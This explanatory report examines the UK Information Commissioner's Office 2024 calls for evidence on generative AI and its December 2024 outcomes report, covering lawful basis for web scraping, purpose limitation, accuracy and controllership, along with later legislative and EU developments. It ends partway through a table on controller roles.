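# The UK Information Commissioner's Office consultation on generative AI, 2024, and its outcomes report

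## How the consultation was run and what force its positions have

Between January and September 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and information rights, published five calls for evidence on generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code. Each call gave the ICO's provisional view of how data protection law applies to one aspect of the technology, and invited responses. The ICO published its conclusions in the outcomes report on 12 December 2024. It kept its positions on three of the five subjects and refined its positions on the other two, web scraping and individual rights.

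Developers train generative models on very large collections of material, much of which they copy from the web with automated software, a practice known as web scraping. These collections include the names, opinions, photographs and life stories of people who have no dealings with the developer and mostly do not know that it holds information about them. UK data protection law derives from a 2016 EU regulation, which predates the first popular chatbots by some years. The law has no specific rule on whether a company may copy a large part of the web to train a generative model, or on what the company must do when someone whose information it copied objects. The ICO has the first responsibility for working out the answers from the law's general rules.

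### The law and the models

The main statute is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), read together with the Data Protection Act 2018. It governs personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Almost any operation on such data, from copying to deletion, counts as processing. An organisation that processes personal data needs a lawful basis, and in 2024 the law offered six, including consent and legitimate interests. An organisation can rely on legitimate interests only if it passes a three-part test of purpose, necessity and balance. The law also sets principles, such as accuracy, and gives people rights to see, correct or erase the data an organisation holds about them.

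In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor acts only on a controller's instructions. Organisations that make those decisions together are joint controllers. Controllers have heavier duties than processors, so companies have a reason to prefer being classed as processors.

A generative model is built and used in stages. A developer collects data and trains the model on it, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. The developer or a customer may then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Finally, a deployer, which may be the same company, puts the model to use in a product or service. Each stage can involve personal data and may have a different controller.

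### Five calls, 214 responses

On its page for the series, the ICO (2024) said that innovators had asked for more clarity and that generative models raise questions that simpler classification and prediction systems do not. It already had guidance on AI, which it said applied equally to generative AI, and it planned to use the responses to update that guidance.

| Call | Subject | Opened (2024) | Closed (2024) | Responses: organisations + public | Survey respondents who agreed |
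|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawful basis for web scraping | 15 January | 1 March | 77 + 16 | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| 2 | Purpose limitation: the limits on reusing data for new purposes | February | 12 April | 46 + 1 | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| 3 | Accuracy of training data and outputs | 12 April | 10 May | 25 + 1 | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| 4 | Individual rights | 15 May | 10 June | 28 + 3 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 5 | Controllership: who is a controller in the supply chain | August | 18 September | 16 + 1 | 5 of 7 (71%) |

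The closing dates come from the ICO's page and the response figures from the outcomes report. Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog seeks views on accuracy of generative AI models* gives the opening date of the third call, and Stephenson Harwood's *ICO's fourth call for evidence on generative AI* (2024) gives that of the fourth. Respondents had more than six weeks for the first call and about four weeks each for the third and fourth, which may explain some of the fall in responses.

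The agreement rates in the last column cover only people who filled in the ICO's online survey (ICO, 2024). Over the whole series, 69 responses came through the survey and 125 by email. The 75% agreement on purpose limitation therefore comes from twelve completed forms and leaves out 30 emails. In the accuracy call, four survey respondents agreed and four were unsure. The outcomes report only summarises the emails, using phrases such as "many" or "several" respondents, and the ICO warns that the summary is not a full record of the views it received.

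The counts also do not quite add up. In the first call, the survey and email figures total 78, but the headline total is 93. The second, fourth and fifth calls fall short by one, three and one. In those three, the survey and email figures together equal the number of organisations alone, so the ICO either left members of the public out of that count or counted them twice in the headline. None of the ICO's positions depends on these gaps. The overall total of 214 (192 from organisations, 22 from the public) counts responses, so an organisation that answered all five calls is counted five times.

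The creative industries sent the most responses to each of the first four calls, with 18, 14, eight and 11 respectively. Law firms, technology companies and trade bodies made up much of the rest, with some research, finance and insurance respondents. Only on controllership did the technology sector send the most, with five responses against one from the creative industries. A fair part of the criticism in the outcomes report came from writers, performers and publishers, who had grievances about copyright as well as personal data.

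As well as taking written responses, the ICO held three roundtables, one each with the creative sector, civil society and technology firms. The British Screen Forum, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research institute) and the trade body techUK helped to arrange them. The ICO also held a workshop with the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

### What respondents expected it to cost

Besides its legal questions, the ICO asked what its positions would mean for organisations in practice, and an annex to the outcomes report gives the answers. About 100 respondents answered, including 16 developers, 24 current users of generative AI and 33 advisers, though a respondent could tick more than one description.

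Thirty-five respondents (39%) expected both costs and benefits, 15 expected benefits, nine expected costs, 13 expected neither and 16 were unsure. The ICO twice calls the 35 a majority, but they are only a plurality. The most frequently chosen benefit was certainty about the rules (39), followed by public confidence in generative AI (30). The most frequently chosen cost was the time needed to understand and apply the approach (20). The annex also contains an arithmetic error, giving a total of 15 for reputational benefits when its figures for the separate calls add up to 27.

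Hardly any respondents estimated the cost of the ICO's positions, and none could give a figure for purpose limitation. The sharpest comments came from respondents who expected the approach to hurt them, including one who foresaw a "fundamental chilling effect" on open-source AI in the UK if developers had to impose controls on those who use their models. The ICO judged the balance of opinion inconclusive and made no major change to its positions in response. It added that low engagement "could imply limited concerns about the potential impact". That reading is generous, because a firm that cannot estimate the cost of a rule may leave the question blank and still worry about it. The ICO's own review of the detailed comments on scraping also suggested that using less scraped data would probably be a net cost for developers.

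### Three corrections that apply throughout

The ICO also corrected seven misconceptions it found in the responses. Three concern whether data protection law applies to generative AI at all.

Some respondents argued that the law should not complicate the development of generative AI. The ICO answered that there is no AI exemption. An organisation that processes personal data has to comply, whatever technology it uses and however useful its product is.

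Many developers said that they did not intend to process personal data and collected it only incidentally. The ICO holds that this makes no difference, because the law applies to the processing regardless of intent. A company that copies a discussion forum to teach its model ordinary English has still copied what the forum's members wrote about themselves.

The remaining correction concerns the difference between "personally identifiable information", or PII, and personal data. Many organisations build their compliance work around PII, which in common use means things like names, addresses and identity numbers. UK law uses the wider category of personal data. A post that gives no name but mentions the writer's job, village and illness may well be personal data if someone could work out who the writer is. A developer that filters out PII and then calls its dataset free of personal data is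 probably wrong, and the ICO warned organisations against misdescribing their processing in this way.

Had the ICO given way on any of these points, many developers could have argued that the five calls did not concern them.

### What kind of authority the positions have

The positions in the outcomes report are the ICO's interpretation of the UK GDPR. They are not legislation and create no duties beyond those already in the statute. The ICO wrote that many organisations were failing to meet their transparency duties and that some processing may be unlawful, but it did not name any developer or decide any case.

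The ICO's positions still carry weight because the ICO also enforces the law. According to *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, fines under the UK GDPR can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that disagrees with the ICO's interpretation may follow its own interpretation at its own risk. To penalise the developer, the ICO would have to show a breach of the UK GDPR, not just a departure from the outcomes report.

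The report did not cover all of the ICO's expectations, so the ICO told readers to keep consulting its core guidance on AI. It also declined to rule on other areas of law. It said that processing that breaches copyright law is also unlawful under data protection law, but that it would not decide what copyright law allows. It acknowledged that the Data (Use and Access) Bill, then before Parliament, might affect its positions. It promised that once the bill became law, it would revise its AI guidance to cover generative AI and consult on the revision.

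### The 2025 Act and the promised guidance

The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. Most of its data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). Several of its changes concern topics the consultation covered, but none overturns any of the ICO's positions.

The largest change concerns decisions that a machine makes about people with no meaningful human involvement, such as turning down a loan. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes how the Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which generally prohibited such decisions with narrow exceptions. The new Articles 22A to 22D permit more of these decisions and rely on safeguards. The change affects what a deployer may do with a finished model but has little bearing on how a developer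 may train one. None of the five calls had dealt with automated decisions.

The Act's definition of research bears on purpose limitation. The UK GDPR treats scientific research, with safeguards, as compatible with whatever purpose an organisation first collected the data for, so a developer able to present its training as research would find reuse easier to defend. Whether commercial model training qualifies is open to argument. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026), a member of the House of Lords objected that section 67 had broadened the definition without robust safeguards, and so risked "corporate data mining under the guise of scientific progress". The Act also added a seventh lawful basis, with no balancing test, for a short list of "recognised legitimate interests" such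 as national security and the detection of crime. Training AI models is not on the list, so a developer that relies on legitimate interests must still pass the full test.

The Act also replaced the ICO with a new body, the Information Commission, which took over its functions and existing powers on 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). References in UK law to the Information Commissioner now mean the Commission. The initials "ICO" are still in ordinary use.

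The most important part of the Act for the standing of the positions may be its power to require codes of practice. Under *Part 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act as amended, the regulator must prepare a code if ministers make regulations requiring one. It must first consult the Secretary of State and, as it thinks appropriate, trade associations, the people whose data is at stake or their representatives. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that regulations requiring a code on AI and automated decision-making came into force on 12 May 2026.

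The minister responsible, Ian Murray, called codes like this one "authoritative, non-binding guidance" in a letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). Ignoring the code would therefore not in itself be unlawful, but Arnold & Porter stress that courts must take a finished code into account in relevant proceedings, and that the regulator must have regard to it when enforcing the law. The outcomes report has no such statutory standing. Murray's letter also explains that the regulations leave AI undefined so that the regulator can choose what to address. Apart from a compulsory part on children's data, the regulator can therefore largely decide how much of the 2024 positions to include in the code.

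The ICO's code has taken longer than planned. In June 2025 the ICO promised it within a year, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In February 2026 another firm, Slaughter and May, described the timing as unclear and noted that separate guidance on automated decisions was also delayed. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), published in March, described the code as still in preparation and committed the ICO to further policy positions that would build on the 2024 series. In August a third firm, Arnold & Porter, did not expect the code to take effect before 2027.

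From 31 March to 29 May 2026, the ICO (2026) sought views on draft guidance about automated decision-making and profiling, which it said would not cover every data protection requirement. This draft is narrower than, and separate from, the promised revision of the core AI guidance. The ICO's *Guidance and practical resources*, an undated web page, refers readers to the outcomes report for the regulator's "updated policy positions" on generative AI.

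By early December 2026 there was still no sign of a draft code or revised core guidance. The trade journal Privacy Laws & Business had published an article on what to expect from the code in *UK Report November 2026* (2026). The closest thing to an update was a set of expectations for developers of generative models, which the Commission published on 8 October 2026. Jameson's *Mind the gap* compares these expectations with the European approach. The Commission also published a report that day on the changes ten large developers had made to their data practices, which Stan (2026) covers in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

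## The lawful basis for training on scraped personal data

The ICO opened the series in January 2024 with its *Generative AI first call for evidence*, which concluded that legitimate interests was the only one of the six lawful bases then available that developers could realistically use to train on scraped personal data. The ICO kept that conclusion in December 2024 but asked developers for more proof. The rules apply equally to developers that scrape the data themselves and to those that obtain a dataset someone else has scraped.

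### Why the other five bases fail

Many respondents asked why the other lawful bases would not be suitable, and the ICO gives its reasons in *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, a chapter of the outcomes report.

Consent, which the creative industries often favoured, does not work as a lawful basis, mainly because developers have no direct relationship with the people whose data they scrape. Someone who posted a holiday photograph in 2011 could not have foreseen that it would be used to train AI. People must also be able to withdraw consent, and removing one person's data from a trained model may require retraining it, which is slow and very expensive.

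The contract basis does not apply because the developer has no contract with the people whose data it scrapes. No legal obligation requires anyone to scrape the web for training data. The vital interests basis covers processing that protects someone's life, which training a model does not do. Some respondents suggested that public bodies could rely on the public task basis, but the activity must be set out in law or form part of the organisation's official role. Commercial developers have no such role, and the ICO thought that public-sector developers would be highly unlikely to qualify.

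These reasons are specific to scraping and to current practice. A company that trains on what its own customers type has a relationship with them, so the objections to consent and contract would need to be reassessed.

If consent were the basis for scraping, a developer would have to ask each person first and leave out anyone who did not answer. Under legitimate interests, it can start without asking if it can justify doing so, and people who dislike the result have to object afterwards. The creative-sector respondents who wanted consent therefore did not get a veto under data protection law. How much protection they have depends on how strictly the ICO applies the three-part test.

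### The three-part test, applied to a discussion forum

Suppose a developer scrapes fifteen years of posts from a public forum where members discuss their jobs, families and illnesses, then trains a general-purpose chatbot on the posts.

The purpose test requires the developer to name a legitimate interest. The ICO accepts a commercial interest in building a model and selling access to it. It also accepts benefits to society, but only if the developer has evidence of them. Several respondents argued that all generative AI is innovative and that any innovation is good for society. The ICO disagreed, pointing to harmful deepfakes and models that leak personal information. A generic or trivial interest can still satisfy the purpose test, but it makes the balancing test harder to pass. The law firm Cripps had proposed that the ICO relax its guidance so that developers would not have to identify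 a specific benefit. The ICO continued to ask for a specific and clear interest, even for models with many possible uses.

The necessity test is a factual test of whether the developer needs to scrape the forum to achieve that interest. The developer fails if it could reasonably do so without high-risk processing that people do not know about.

The balancing test weighs the developer's interest against the interests and rights of the forum's members. The ICO divides the possible harms into upstream and downstream. Upstream harm comes from collecting the data. Members do not know that the developer has their posts, so they cannot exercise their rights over them or judge how the copying affects them. Downstream harm comes from use of the finished model, which might produce false statements about a member or help a fraudster write a phishing email tailored to that person. *Major AI Firms Pledge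 Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) describes a later ICO warning about a growing number of reports that people can extract training data from models, including email signatures and passwords.

How a developer releases a model doesn't change the upstream harm, but it does affect the downstream harm, because some methods leave the developer with much more control than others.

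If the developer offers the chatbot on its own platform, the ICO expects the developer to exercise "complete control" over how people use it. The developer can refuse requests for information about forum members, watch for misuse and change the system when something goes wrong. If it has claimed a benefit to society, it must also be able to show that people's use of the model produces that benefit. "Complete control" is optimistic because no developer can foresee everything users will type, but every request passes through the developer's own systems.

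The developer may instead sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software query the model without having a copy of it. A recruitment firm might use the model to assess job applicants, some of whom once wrote on the forum about their health. The developer can still filter outputs, limit the kinds of query it accepts, monitor use and forbid particular uses by contract. But the recruitment firm designs the product and knows the applicants, so the developer now depends partly on its customer's good conduct.

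Developers have the least control over a model when they publish its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then download the weights and run a private copy. The developer may never learn that someone is using the model to compile profiles of forum members, and it can do little to show that the model has brought any promised benefit to society. The ICO thought contractual controls might reduce the risk if the developer could also show that users complied with them. Training on the same scraped posts could therefore pass the balancing test for a hosted chatbot but fail it for a downloadable model.

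Some firms argued that licences and terms of use already protect people when a developer releases a model openly. The ICO replied in December that such terms must contain data protection requirements, and that the developer must make sure users meet them. It did not explain how a developer could do this for thousands of anonymous downloads. One respondent's fear of a chilling effect on open-source AI therefore reflected a real difficulty, although the ICO's position does not prohibit open release. A developer could still reduce the risk before release, for instance by filtering personal data out of the training set.

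### How the view of necessity changed

In January the ICO understood that most generative AI training required the volume of data that large-scale scraping provides. It saw little evidence that developers could manage with smaller, proprietary databases, and it invited views on this. In December the ICO wrote that necessity "is not a settled issue". Developers who say they need to scrape should now explain why they cannot use a different source.

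Technology firms defended the ICO's January view, arguing that training requires more data than they can get without scraping, and that varied data improves a model's performance and helps to avoid bias and inaccuracy. Many respondents from the creative industries said developers could instead license datasets from publishers. The ICO changed its view after receiving evidence that publishers sometimes collect personal data directly from people and license it transparently.

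That evidence shows that another source exists, but not that it is large or varied enough to train a leading model. The law firm Cooley made this criticism, saying it was unclear why the ICO thought the young licensing market could supply enough personal data for the latest models. Cooley is right about the gap in the evidence, but the ICO said only that alternatives "may be feasible" and left developers to show why those alternatives would not suit them. Putting the burden on developers seems reasonable, because they know far more about their training data than the regulator does.

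The test will still be awkward to apply. A developer cannot easily tell how well a model would perform on licensed data alone without paying to train one. The answer also depends on how the developer describes its aim, because a chatbot that can discuss anything needs more varied material than a tool for summarising insurance claims.

The ICO also did not say whether a source is unsuitable only because it costs too much. One respondent, whose comments the ICO reproduced in its annex on costs, suggested valuing scraped data partly by what it saves "compared to alternative methods". This seems to imply that alternatives exist but cost more. Only two respondents to the first call selected the cost of proprietary datasets as one they expected to bear.

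Various responses mentioned synthetic data, which a model generates to imitate the patterns in real data. The ICO considered it unclear how far developers could rely on synthetic data for large amounts of training material. They would still need some real data to train the model that generates it.

Other respondents thought the discussion came too late, since the leading models had already been trained on scraped data. The ICO made no exception for those models. It encouraged developers to look for other data sources where possible and promised to discuss necessity further with companies, academics and campaign groups.

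### Transparency and the balance of interests

A developer that proves it needs to scrape still has to pass the balancing test. Scraping for training meets two criteria on the ICO's list of high-risk activities because it involves innovative technology and is "invisible processing", which means people don't know their data is being processed. The developer must therefore carry out a data protection impact assessment, a formal analysis of the risks to people and ways to reduce them.

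Civil society groups and the creative industries argued that people's rights would outweigh the developer's interests in most cases, because people lose control of their data and cannot tell how its use will affect them. AI developers answered that generative AI's benefits to society should count heavily. Everyone who commented on safeguards accepted that transparency mattered, and one civil society organisation proposed a registry of AI systems to provide it.

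The ICO linked transparency to the balancing test because people need it to exercise their rights. Forum members, for example, cannot object to a developer's use of their posts if they do not know the developer has them. That loss of control weighs against the developer, so a developer whose poor transparency contributes to it is "likely to struggle" with the test. Article 14 of the UK GDPR already requires developers to inform people, but Almond (2024), the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, described "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data, in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information*.

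The ICO wants developers to give specific, accessible information that lets people and publishers understand what personal data the developers have collected. It also expects developers to test and review these measures. Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025) lists this expectation first among its points for companies.

The ICO gave transparency so much attention partly because it had little else to rely on. It had asked for evidence on safeguards and received many technical suggestions, but some were theoretical or at the proof-of-concept stage, and it lacked enough verifiable evidence to judge whether the rest worked in practice.

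Telling people that their data is used for training is a weak safeguard by itself. Few members of an old forum will see a notice on a developer's website, and those who do will benefit only if the developer can act on their objections. The ICO called better transparency "a first step".

People's reasonable expectations also affect the balance. The ICO rejected the argument that the public expects data to be processed in a certain way because many companies do it. The argument is especially weak when the use is new and invisible, or comes years after people gave their information for another purpose. Someone who asked a forum for advice in 2012 had no reason to expect that a language model would be trained on the question.

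A few respondents relied on court decisions about search engines, which also collect their material by crawling the web. The ICO accepted that the collection was similar but considered the two different in important ways. A search engine indexes and ranks information for the public to find, whereas a generative model combines information into something new. Search engines also let people have results about themselves delisted, while AI developers' current practices make an equivalent request difficult. The ICO concluded only that the logic of the search-engine cases "may not be applicable", so a developer with a workable removal procedure would have a better argument than most.

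The ICO also told developers to consider the financial effects on people. Its example was a fashion model who loses income because an AI system uses their personal data to create an avatar that replaces them in a fashion show. The test therefore covers the livelihoods of performers and other creative workers as well as their privacy. It gives them no right to payment, and it helps only where the material is personal data. That depends on whether anyone can identify the person, perhaps with the help of metadata or a facial recognition search engine. A portrait will often qualify, but an unsigned wallpaper pattern probably will not.

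### Copyright and special category data

A developer can pass the three-part test and still break the law. Many respondents from the creative industries argued that scraping their work without permission breaches the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 and therefore lacks a lawful basis under data protection law.

The ICO explained in January 2024 that a developer needs a valid lawful basis and must also avoid breaching other law, including copyright and contract law. If a court found that the scraping had infringed copyright, even a good legitimate interests assessment would not be enough. The ICO will not rule on copyright, so creators who want an answer have to look to the courts or Parliament.

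Developers face a harder problem with special category data, which covers information about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive matters. An organisation that processes it needs a condition from Article 9 of the UK GDPR as well as a lawful basis. Civil society respondents found it difficult to see how a developer training a generative model could meet an Article 9 condition.

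The ICO had not focused on special category data in January, and its December answer was brief. It said it was examining developers' use of such data, and that intent matters no more for it than for other personal data, except where someone could infer a sensitive fact but the organisation does not intend to. A forum member's account of her cancer treatment is therefore special category data whatever the developer intended. A complaint about parking near a mosque might allow a guess at the writer's religion, but it would fall outside Article 9 if the developer does not intend to make that guess.

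The regulator returned to the subject in its October 2026 expectations for developers. According to Jameson, no Article 9 condition applies neatly or generally to model development, although training often requires broad collection that risks capturing special category data.

### The European opinion of the same month

On 17 December 2024, five days after the outcomes report, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The EDPB brings together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states, and the Irish authority had requested the opinion. It does not bind the ICO, but UK and EU data protection law have the same origin, and many large developers have to comply with both.

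The EDPB also accepted that legitimate interests could be a basis for training, subject to the same three-part test and a case-by-case assessment. It thinks scraping can breach duties on transparency, accuracy and data minimisation. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys considers the ICO and the EDPB broadly aligned on scraping.

Unlike the ICO, the EDPB did not go through the other lawful bases and exclude them. It also suggested more specific safeguards, including leaving out certain websites and kinds of data, respecting machine-readable signals that a site refuses scraping, and keeping a list of people who have opted out.

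The opinion also addressed what happens after a developer trains a model unlawfully, which the ICO's chapter on scraping did not cover. If the model still contains personal data, the earlier breach may affect whether anyone can lawfully use it, and a company that deploys another's model should make appropriate checks on how the developer trained it. If the model is anonymous and its operation involves no personal data, the earlier breach should not affect its later use.

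The EDPB addressed special category data, which the opinion did not analyse, in its draft Guidelines 03/2026 on scraping for generative AI. Jameson explains that the draft would allow some incidental collection of such data to fall outside the Article 9 prohibition, case by case. The processing would have to resemble that of a search engine, and the developer must not have intended to collect the data. It must also have been difficult to know beforehand that scraping would capture the data, and the developer must take steps to prevent its dissemination.

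The EDPB based this on *GC and Others*, a ruling about search engines by the EU's Court of Justice. The ICO had warned developers in 2024 not to assume that such cases would help them, and had said that intention was irrelevant to whether data falls within Article 9. If the EDPB adopts the draft, a developer may have a defence in the EU that would be harder to use in the UK.

### Whether any developer has met the conditions

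In January 2024 the ICO wrote that training on scraped data "can be feasible" for developers who take their legal obligations seriously and can prove it. It added that readers should not take the document as a sign that any particular form of processing complied with the law. The December report did not judge individual developers either, so no developer can cite it as proof of compliance, and anyone complaining about a developer would still have to show what that developer did wrong.

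The law firm EM Law (2026) said in May 2026 that the ICO's position seemed unchanged since the report. In October the ICO again told developers to identify a lawful basis and, as Poireault reports, to show that their safeguards "materially reduce risk".

By then, the ICO's dealings with ten large developers had led to some changes in their paperwork. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, Apple agreed to update its legitimate interests assessment, the document in which a company records its reasoning on the three-part test. Apple will add details of why it processes training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters. These details are central to the purpose and balancing tests, so it is striking that a company of Apple's size still had to add them almost two years after the outcomes report.

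The regulator also acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with data protection law, and said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. The remark concerned data protection law in general and does not mean that every developer fails the three-part test. But the ICO would have had little reason to raise the matter with the government if it were satisfied that the leading models already complied. Stan and Privacy Laws & Business describe commitments from the ten companies and continued monitoring by the ICO, but report no finding on whether any of the companies had a valid lawful basis for its past scraping.

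## Purpose, accuracy and the division of responsibility

A developer cannot justify its use of personal data without saying what the use is for. In December 2024 the ICO kept its positions on how developers should define their purposes, on accuracy, and on who counts as a controller. These subjects are connected because a model's purpose determines how accurate it has to be, and an organisation that decides the purpose is a controller.

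### A separate purpose for each stage

The purpose limitation principle requires an organisation to decide why it wants personal data before processing it, and to be open about the reason. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence* applied this principle to the stages of building a model. Collecting web data, training a model on it and building an application on that model are separate purposes, even if one company does all three.

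Suppose the developer that scraped the discussion forum trains a general language model on the posts, then builds an assistant that answers questions about late parcels. The members' accounts of their illnesses may help teach the model ordinary English, but the assistant does not need them. If the developer recorded one purpose for the whole project, it could not show which data it needed at each stage. It would also struggle to explain the project to the forum's members or establish that each part was lawful.

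Training data is expensive to assemble, so developers often want to reuse it. A developer that wants to train a second model on the forum posts must first carry out a compatibility assessment, which compares the new purpose with its original purpose for collecting the data. A key factor for the ICO is what people reasonably expected when the processing began. The assessment may be easier for a company that deals directly with the people concerned. A developer that scraped its data can try publicity campaigns and prominent privacy notices, and can reduce the effect on people by anonymising the data. If the new purpose is still incompatible, the developer has to establish a new, separate purpose.

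Most respondents supported the separation of purposes. Technology trade bodies objected that development and deployment are cyclical in practice, for example when a model keeps learning while people use it. They are right about the engineering, but someone who types a question into a chatbot wants an answer, and training on that question is a different use of it, even if it happens immediately.

### How specific a purpose has to be

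The ICO wants developers to state their purpose in enough detail that they, the people in the training data, the people whose data the finished application handles, and the ICO can all understand why and how the developer uses the data. It warned that developers who give their purpose as "developing a generative AI model" are likely to have difficulties. Almost any personal data could serve that purpose, so it gives no way of judging whether a developer needs a particular kind of data or whether the developer's interests outweigh those of the people concerned.

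Developers and some law firms replied that it is hard to be explicit about purpose when training a general-purpose model, because its uses are open-ended. Some civil society groups thought it impossible to define a specific purpose when training a model. If they were right, nobody could train a general-purpose model in compliance with the principle.

The ICO kept its position. It had already conceded that purposes are harder to define precisely at the early stages, but it said developers should still consider what the model will be able to do and what kinds of deployment could result. Most respondents agreed that fine-tuning is easier to describe, because it has a narrower aim and uses less data.

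Some financial firms that deploy models worried that developers would define purposes so narrowly that they ruled out useful applications. The ICO did not address this directly. Under its approach, a deployer defines the purpose of its own application, so any such restriction would probably come from the developer's licence terms. Trade bodies also feared that stating a detailed purpose would reveal product plans to competitors. The ICO replied that data protection law recognises trade secrets, and that a meaningful explanation need not include source code or proprietary algorithms.

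The ICO has ruled out the vaguest statements of purpose, but its outcomes report gives no examples of a sufficiently specific one. Respondents of every kind asked for examples, and the ICO said it would consider the request when it next revised its AI guidance. A developer might write that it is training a text model to summarise, translate and draft business documents, and that it will sell the model through an API. That wording covers both function and deployment, but the developer cannot know whether the ICO would accept it. It is also unclear what the developer of a chatbot meant to cover every subject should write.

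### Two meanings of accuracy

Engineers and lawyers mean different things by "accuracy". The accuracy principle in the UK GDPR requires personal data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for their purposes. The ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence* uses "statistical accuracy" to mean how often an AI system's output is correct.

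A system can have high statistical accuracy and still create a legal problem. If a model summarises 99 complaints correctly and records in the hundredth that a customer threatened staff when she did not, its statistical accuracy is 99%, but the company now holds false information about her. The ICO does not, however, require generative models to be right every time. Under the legal principle, an organisation may keep historical records that are out of date, or opinions that are not factually accurate, if its purpose allows for them.

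How accurate a generative AI model's outputs must be depends on what the model is used for. In the ICO's examples, a model that helps game designers think up storylines does not necessarily need accurate outputs, and may even attach invented facts to real people. A model that summarises customer complaints does need accurate outputs, which must both reflect the documents and contain correct information about the customer.

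The creative industries objected to the games example. Performers and other creators worried that a model could misrepresent them, whatever its user meant to create. One law firm thought accuracy mattered less for creative uses because nobody presents the output as fact. That argument is reasonable while only the game's designers see the storyline, but it is weaker if a player believes an invented crime really happened. The ICO acknowledged the concerns about deepfakes and the use of people's likenesses, and noted that the Online Safety Act, copyright law and criminal law also apply.

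### What developers and deployers each have to do

The ICO divides the work on accuracy between the two. It expects developers to:

- know how far their training data consists of current facts, and how far of historical material, inferences, opinions or AI-generated information about people;
- work out and document how the accuracy of that data affects the model's outputs;
- consider whether the model is statistically accurate enough for its purpose, and what any shortfall means for the accuracy principle;
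- explain all of this clearly to deployers and end users.

It expects deployers to:

- consider how inaccurate data and outputs could affect people, and reduce the risk before launch, for instance by restricting queries or filtering outputs;
- tell users how statistically accurate the application is and what it is for;
- monitor how people use it, and improve the information and restrictions if necessary.

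If a model is not accurate enough for some uses, the developer should also prevent those uses, through its contracts or by monitoring customers who use its API. For consumer services, the ICO suggested labelling outputs as AI-generated or not factually accurate, and scoring the reliability of each answer.

One law firm warned against relying on communication, because if a disclaimer is enough for compliance, a developer has less reason to spend money on making the model more accurate. The ICO did not respond to this point specifically, but its position partly answers it, since a label cannot make an unreliable model suitable for summarising complaints. Others doubted that the proposed measures would work. Technology respondents pointed out that watermarks are of limited use in text and do not last well, and one developer said that it could not always monitor what users generate. The ICO accepted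 that some of its suggestions were emerging practices, and said it had received little evidence on whether they were viable.

### The objection about ground truth

The most fundamental objection on accuracy came from several respondents, including a large developer, who said it would be impossible to verify whether the personal data in a training set is correct, because there is no "ground truth" to check it against. A developer would have to trace each statement to its source and then establish that the source was right. The respondents also said that training only on verified personal data would make models worse by reducing the variety of the material.

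The ICO accepted that there "can be limitations to validating ground truth", but not that developers could therefore disregard the accuracy of their data. Inaccurate training data is connected to inaccurate outputs, and developers must understand how accurate their data is and be open about it. Accurate data will not stop a model from producing false information, but the ICO thinks it can "constrain the margin of error".

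The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nobody can check fifteen years of forum posts for truth, but a developer can know that it has used a forum, that the posts are mostly opinion and anecdote, and that many are old. In its list for developers, the ICO asks mainly for this kind of knowledge. A harder question is how developers can reconcile the legal duty of accuracy with giving extra weight in training to social media posts that attracted a lot of engagement, since a false story about someone may attract more attention than a true one. The ICO asked this in April 2024 but did not return to it in December.

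Respondents also disagreed about who should be responsible for inaccurate output. Developers said it was chiefly deployers and users, who decide what the model is for. A financial services respondent argued that developers remain primarily accountable for the quality of the output, even if they cannot foresee every use. The ICO said that developers, deployers and users need to communicate clearly, but this does not settle who is liable when they don't, which depends partly on who is a controller.

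### Who controls the processing

In its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the ICO explained that the roles of controller and processor depend on who has real influence and control over the purposes and means of processing. Companies usually assign these roles in a contract, with the customer as controller and the supplier as processor, but the contract does not necessarily decide the matter. Each processing activity needs its own assessment, so a developer can be a controller for one activity and a processor for another in the same deal.

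A processor can make day-to-day decisions about hardware, computing resources and security, but not what the ICO calls overarching decisions, including what types of data to use, where to get them and what to use them for.

A law firm that uses a language model to summarise legal documents decides the purpose and context, so it is a controller. If the model is closed-access, meaning that customers reach it only through the developer's service, the firm has no part in choosing the training data, the model's design or the protections against known risks, and may not know what was chosen. The ICO argues that these choices partly determine how the model will process data in use, including how often it makes mistakes and whether its results are biased. Because the developer still influences the means of processing and often shares objectives with the customer, the two are likely to be joint controllers.

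The ICO was also worried about accountability. If the contract makes the law firm the sole controller, the firm is responsible for risks it may be unable to find or fix. The firm can either ask the developer for enough information to make informed decisions, or acknowledge that it does not control part of the processing and identify who does.

Responsibility is divided differently for open-access models, whose weights or other core parts the developer has released. A company that modifies such a model on its own computers for its own purposes is likely to be a separate controller. The developer remains responsible for its decision to release the model. If the released files contain personal data, publishing them is itself processing, and the developer cannot take them back.

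### Company A's model and company B's data

In the ICO's Scenario 1, Company A builds a closed-access model called Core. Company B, which might be an insurer, wants a version trained on its own customer data. The ICO calls this version Core-2.

| Activity | Roles |
|---|---|
| A collects training data and trains Core | A is a controller |
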